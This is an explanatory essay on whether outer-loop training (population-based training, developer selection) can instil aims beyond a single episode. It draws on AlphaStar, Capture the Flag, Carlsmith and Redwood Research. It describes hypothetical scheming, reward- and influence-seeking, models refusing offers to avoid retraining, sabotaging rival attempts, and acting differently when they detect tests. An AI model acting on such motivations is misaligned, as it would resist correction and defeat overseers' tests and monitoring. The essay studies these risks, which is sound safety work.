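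Even when premise 1 holds, the outer loop mostly rewards ordinary skill. An agent that plays each game well will also do well over a thousand games, whatever its goals are.

Premise 2 requires a link between games that an agent can use. Without one, the same move is best for "win this game" and "win as many games as possible" in every position, so no score can distinguish the two goals. If there is a link, the agent also has to know about it and judge correctly when a later benefit is worth losing a game. An agent that deliberately loses games for a benefit that never comes does worse than one that ignores the future, and the inner loop trains against deliberate losses whether or not the benefit comes.

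The weakest part of the argument is the step to its conclusion, because selection responds to results and many different networks produce the same results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

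Copying weights is even less selective than gradient updates, because a copy includes all of a network's aims, useful or not. An aim that extends beyond the current game could therefore spread through a population just because the network that has it also plays a good opening, and it could disappear just as accidentally.

The argument holds only with the extra premise that aiming at later success is the most likely way for a network to achieve it. People who think about the problem disagree most about this premise.

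### Habits or planners

In a standard thought experiment, 100 AI systems collect stamps. Each gets a reward at the end of the day for that day's stamps, and gradient descent updates its weights every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. One reading is that the outer loop will produce systems that try to maximise stamps over all days.

Sceptics reply that this kind of training will produce systems that repeat whatever brought in stamps in the past. Some of those habits may take several days to bring in stamps, such as writing to stamp dealers before running out of stamps to collect. A collector can write these letters without predicting what they will achieve. Reward and copying strengthen the behaviour that preceded them, and neither requires the network to represent "stamps over all days".

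The case for planners is that they can adapt faster than systems that run on habits. A system with a model of its surroundings can work out that a new post office rule makes letters useless, and stop sending them at once. A system that runs on habits will keep sending them until it has lost stamps, and perhaps until the next copy step. Over enough rule changes, the planner should collect more stamps and be copied more often.

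Whether planners do better therefore depends on how often the rules change and how much time planning takes. Suppose planners spend part of each day thinking and collect 95 stamps a day whatever happens. Collectors with good habits get 100 a day in ordinary times, but nothing for 50 days after the rules change. Planners then have the higher average only if the rules change more than once every 1,000 days on average.

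However, the outer loop selects agents before that average is reached. In an ordinary interval, every planner ranks below every collector with good habits. If planners are no more than half the population, the first copy step after an ordinary interval removes all of them. Because the selection horizon is short, a planner's advantage has to appear before the population loses its planners.

Evidence from the board game Go supports both sides. Programs that search ahead through possible moves are stronger than programs that play straight from a trained network, which supports the view that planning wins when it is available. However, a planner is limited by how accurately it estimates the promise of each position, and opponents have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into positions the programs misjudge. Defenders of planning answer that networks without search are even easier to fool.

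Both sides can be right about Go, and the question of aims across games would still be open. If designers build a program that searches for a win, adding population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop doesn't turn the search into a habit. It also doesn't extend the search beyond the current game, because the designers wrote the goal into the code. For an outer loop to produce planners with cross-game aims, training must be able to change the goal.

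In the Capture the Flag experiment, the outer loop changed the agents' internal rewards, but all of those rewards were for events within a match. Mutation could increase an agent's reward for tagging opponents, but it could not add a reward for anything in the next match. AlphaStar has neither a built-in search nor an evolving reward. Its network chooses each action directly, so any planning would have to be learned and done inside the network.

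### Aims that training does not reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning could also produce an agent that cares about later episodes, even though it doesn't reward this. AI safety researchers call this an inner alignment failure, because the fault lies in how the network generalised. If PBT instead rewards success across episodes and produces agents that seek it, they call it an outer alignment failure, because the training worked as built but the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

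Removing the copy step or using context swapping takes away a reward for cross-episode behaviour. Neither affects an aim that never depended on that reward, so such an aim needs a different remedy.

Carlsmith argues that such aims could arise because goals do not come with time limits by default. Suppose developers train a model to solve maths problems and allow five minutes for each. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for the model to learn, and if it does, it may still care after five minutes whether anyone has solved the problem. Limiting its concern to the episode would take extra work.

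The discount factor sets how much each later step counts within an episode, but it doesn't limit what an agent cares about to that episode. Standard reinforcement learning has no corresponding number for the next episode. If one episode runs into another, as it might for a system working in the real world, an agent may keep discounting in the same way past a boundary that exists only in the training code.

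Carlsmith gives human evolution as an example of a process that produced goals with a longer time horizon than it could select for. Life has been evolving for a few billion years, so natural selection can't have favoured anyone for effects a trillion years away. Yet some people try to influence the very distant future, often after reflecting on what they value. Carlsmith gives the analogy limited weight because many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

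However, gradient updates don't directly support an aim beyond the episode, and they weaken it whenever it reduces reward. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing an appeal for future generations to solve the problem, training would penalise that behaviour. Developers can also provoke such choices deliberately, for example by offering a model that seeks gold coins the chance to give up coins now for more later, and penalising the model if it accepts.

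Both considerations are much weaker in StarCraft. Each game starts afresh, so an agent that wants to win every game it ever plays never has a reason to sacrifice the current one. Training would neither penalise that aim nor distinguish it from the aim of winning the current game. If the agent has no concept of other games, there may be no fact about which of the two aims it has.

### What counts as the episode under an outer loop?

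Carlsmith's incentivized episode is the span of consequences that training directly pressures a model to care about. The concept is harder to apply when training includes an outer loop, because he explains it through gradients and a copy step isn't a gradient update. On his account, training can't penalize a model for ignoring consequences that no gradient update ever responded to, so if training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months. But he also lists outer loops among the things that can reward a model for looking beyond a single game.

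The choice makes a large difference in some systems and none in others.

| System | Episode if only gradients count | Episode if copy decisions count too |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma test with PBT | One step | Several steps, and in principle the whole run |
| Capture the Flag | One five-minute match | In principle the whole run of about 450,000 matches |
| AlphaStar's October league | One game | One game |

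If only gradients count in defining an episode, an agent that PBT had rewarded for seeking later wins would have a "beyond-episode" goal. It would be classed with agents that had developed the same goal by accident, and the distinction between outer and inner failures would disappear. The short episode might also falsely reassure designers, because the gradients would stop at the end of a match while PBT's copy step kept rewarding agents for sacrificing the current match to win later ones.

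Counting copy decisions avoids this and fits Carlsmith's reasoning better. He requires that consequences happen and that training then respond to them. A copy step qualifies because it overwrites an agent's weights in response to how its games went. But the episode then lasts until the end of the run, even if a consequence a hundred intervals away has almost no effect on which lineages survive. Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradients in many cases.

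It is clearer to state the gradient and selection horizons separately, because a single length can't show both how far the pressure reaches and how strong it is. For example, Capture the Flag has a gradient horizon of one match and a selection horizon of many matches, with pressure that weakens as the delay grows.

### Agents that want to be selected

Another approach is to work out which motivations would survive the selection process. The behavioral selection model, from 2025, treats a network as a collection of computations that influence its actions. Each computation gains or loses influence depending on the results of the behaviour it causes. To judge a possible motivation, one works out what an agent with that motivation would do, and how those actions would affect the chance that the motivation still shapes the agent's behaviour later.

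*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this model to compare three kinds of motivation that could all do about equally well in training. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that selection would make possible, such as long-term power. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives that together happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour.

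Fitness-seekers differ in how far ahead they look. One may want the highest reward for the whole episode. Another may care only about the return that follows a single action, which is the quantity a basic policy-gradient update uses. An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, and will give up reward if necessary.

A reward-seeker and an influence-seeker would respond differently to what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". Suppose developers truthfully offer a model a large reward for doing something harmful, and the model knows that accepting will lead them to retrain it before release. A reward-seeker would accept because it doesn't care what happens after this episode, while an influence-seeker would refuse because accepting would end its influence.

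There are several reasons to expect fitness-seekers. Wanting to be selected is useful in every training task, so training may strengthen that goal more often than a drive that helps in only a few. A fitness-seeker also needs less reasoning than a schemer, which has to remember that it wants selection only as a means to something else. If that extra reasoning never affects behaviour in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving an agent that just wants to be selected.

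Details of the training algorithm can favour influence-seekers in particular. Some methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, typically to around 20%, and beyond that limit a higher return brings no further reinforcement. A network that took risks for an enormous return would therefore gain less influence than one that aimed at influence directly. However, Redwood Research notes that training might instead produce a network that cares less about very large returns.

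There are also substantial arguments against expecting the agents to care about anything beyond the current game. An agent with a kludge of motivations can be just as fit as one that seeks fitness, and habits are quicker to use than reasoning about selection. Training also stops long before it has found the fittest possible motivation. Many language models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain exploits that would have earned more reward, so training never reinforces them. What a network tries early in training may determine what it can learn later.

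The withering argument also weakens the case for expecting influence-seekers. During training, seeking influence usually means earning reward, so a willingness to sacrifice reward could go unused and fade. Redwood Research describes its categories as idealised extremes and expects real motivations to be mixed.

In PBT, being selected literally means that a network's weights are copied. In Capture the Flag, the outer loop scored wins, so an agent that cared only about its internal rewards would not be maximally fit. A perfect fitness-seeker would try to maximize its rating at its next comparison with another agent. But the agents saw only their screens and the points they earned, not ratings or comparisons. Drives to capture flags and stop opponents explain their behaviour as well as fitness-seeking does, and require much less of the network.

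Redwood Research also describes a fitness-seeker that wants more reward than other attempts at the same task. Some methods for training language models have the model attempt a task several times and reinforce each attempt according to how it compares with the rest. If one attempt could sabotage the others, training would reinforce the sabotage, just as selection in a small population rewards an agent for harming its rivals. Here the rivals are other attempts by the same model.

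### What AlphaStar could know about its league

AlphaStar's agents had no information they could use to plan for the league. The observations that Vinyals and colleagues list include the units, the map, the player's resources and the progress of the current game. They do not include win rates against past players, a countdown to the next snapshot or reset, or any record of previous games, so an agent could not tell from them how many games it had already played.

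This makes a deliberate cross-game strategy very unlikely. An agent can't lose on purpose to meet easier or harder opponents if it can't learn that results affect matchmaking. A habit could form without that information, as the prisoner's dilemma agents show, but something would have to reinforce it, and neither the gradients nor the league's rules do.

DeepMind reported no aim beyond the current game in any of its agents. This is only weak evidence that they had none, because none of the published tests looked for one. The better evidence is that the agents weren't rewarded for such an aim and lacked the knowledge to act on it.

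Large language models are different because they learn about AI training from the text they are trained on. They can describe reinforcement learning, and recent ones increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect what it does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model may behave more carefully when it suspects a test, or it may only phrase its answer differently. The figures don't show that the model has aims beyond the episode.

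They do show that a barrier present in AlphaStar is missing in language models. A language model with a long-term aim could work out that its behaviour in training will affect its future weights, even if no outer loop ever rewarded it for acting on that fact. It could also acquire long-term aims without selection, for example by imitating people in its training text who plan years ahead.

These aims are also harder to remove once a model understands training. Offering it fewer coins now for more coins later may no longer reveal what it wants because, as Carlsmith notes, a model that really wants coins for all time might turn the offer down to avoid being retrained. Developers would then depend more on monitoring what the model does. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate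 that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent could create a long-term aim because an aware model with such an aim would try hard to score well. He finds this uncertain, since gradient descent makes tiny changes that each have to raise the reward, and making a model care slightly further ahead may not raise it until the model cares far enough ahead to have a reason to protect its goals.

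### Developers as a slow outer loop

Developers also try several learning methods, train several versions, discard the ones they dislike and build on the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this "grad student descent". It fits the definition of an outer loop, and it can favour traits that help across episodes, since developers look at a model's overall record. Carlsmith thinks it is generally weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is.

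The strength of selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to double the share of candidates that have some trait. Picking the best of N runs can make a trait at most N times as common, which is log₂ N bits. A choice among 10 runs therefore supplies at most 3.3 bits, and a choice among 1,000 about 10. In PBT with the top-20% rule, a rare trait can become roughly twice as common at each copy step, which is about one bit per round. Ten rounds can select as strongly as a choice among 1,024 separate runs, and PBT often has many more than ten rounds.

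These are upper limits, reached only if the trait decides the outcome. In practice, most of the selection acts on other differences between runs, such as the learning rate or luck. An aim that slightly improves a model's record would receive a small fraction of a bit of selection.

Suppose that 1% of runs produce a model with a cross-episode aim, and that developers always prefer such a model when they have one, without knowing why. If they choose from 10 runs, they end up with such a model only about 10% of the time. If 30% of runs produce one, they end up with it 97% of the time. Choosing among 10 runs applies only a few bits of selection, which is enough to reliably establish the aim only if training already produces it fairly often.

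Developers can add to those bits by starting each new model from the weights of the last one they chose. Three successive choices among 10 versions supply up to 10 bits, the same as one choice among 1,000, if the trait survives the training in between. DeepMind started new agents in the October league only from supervised agents, so selection could not accumulate this way. It can accumulate when language-model developers build a new version on an old one.

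The selection criteria matter as much as the number of bits of selection. If developers reject every model that accepts the offer in an honest test, they remove the reward-seekers that accept it. Redwood Research warns that this may leave influence-seekers, which refuse the offer for reasons the developers would dislike just as much. Very little selection is enough to produce this outcome if both kinds are already common among the candidates.
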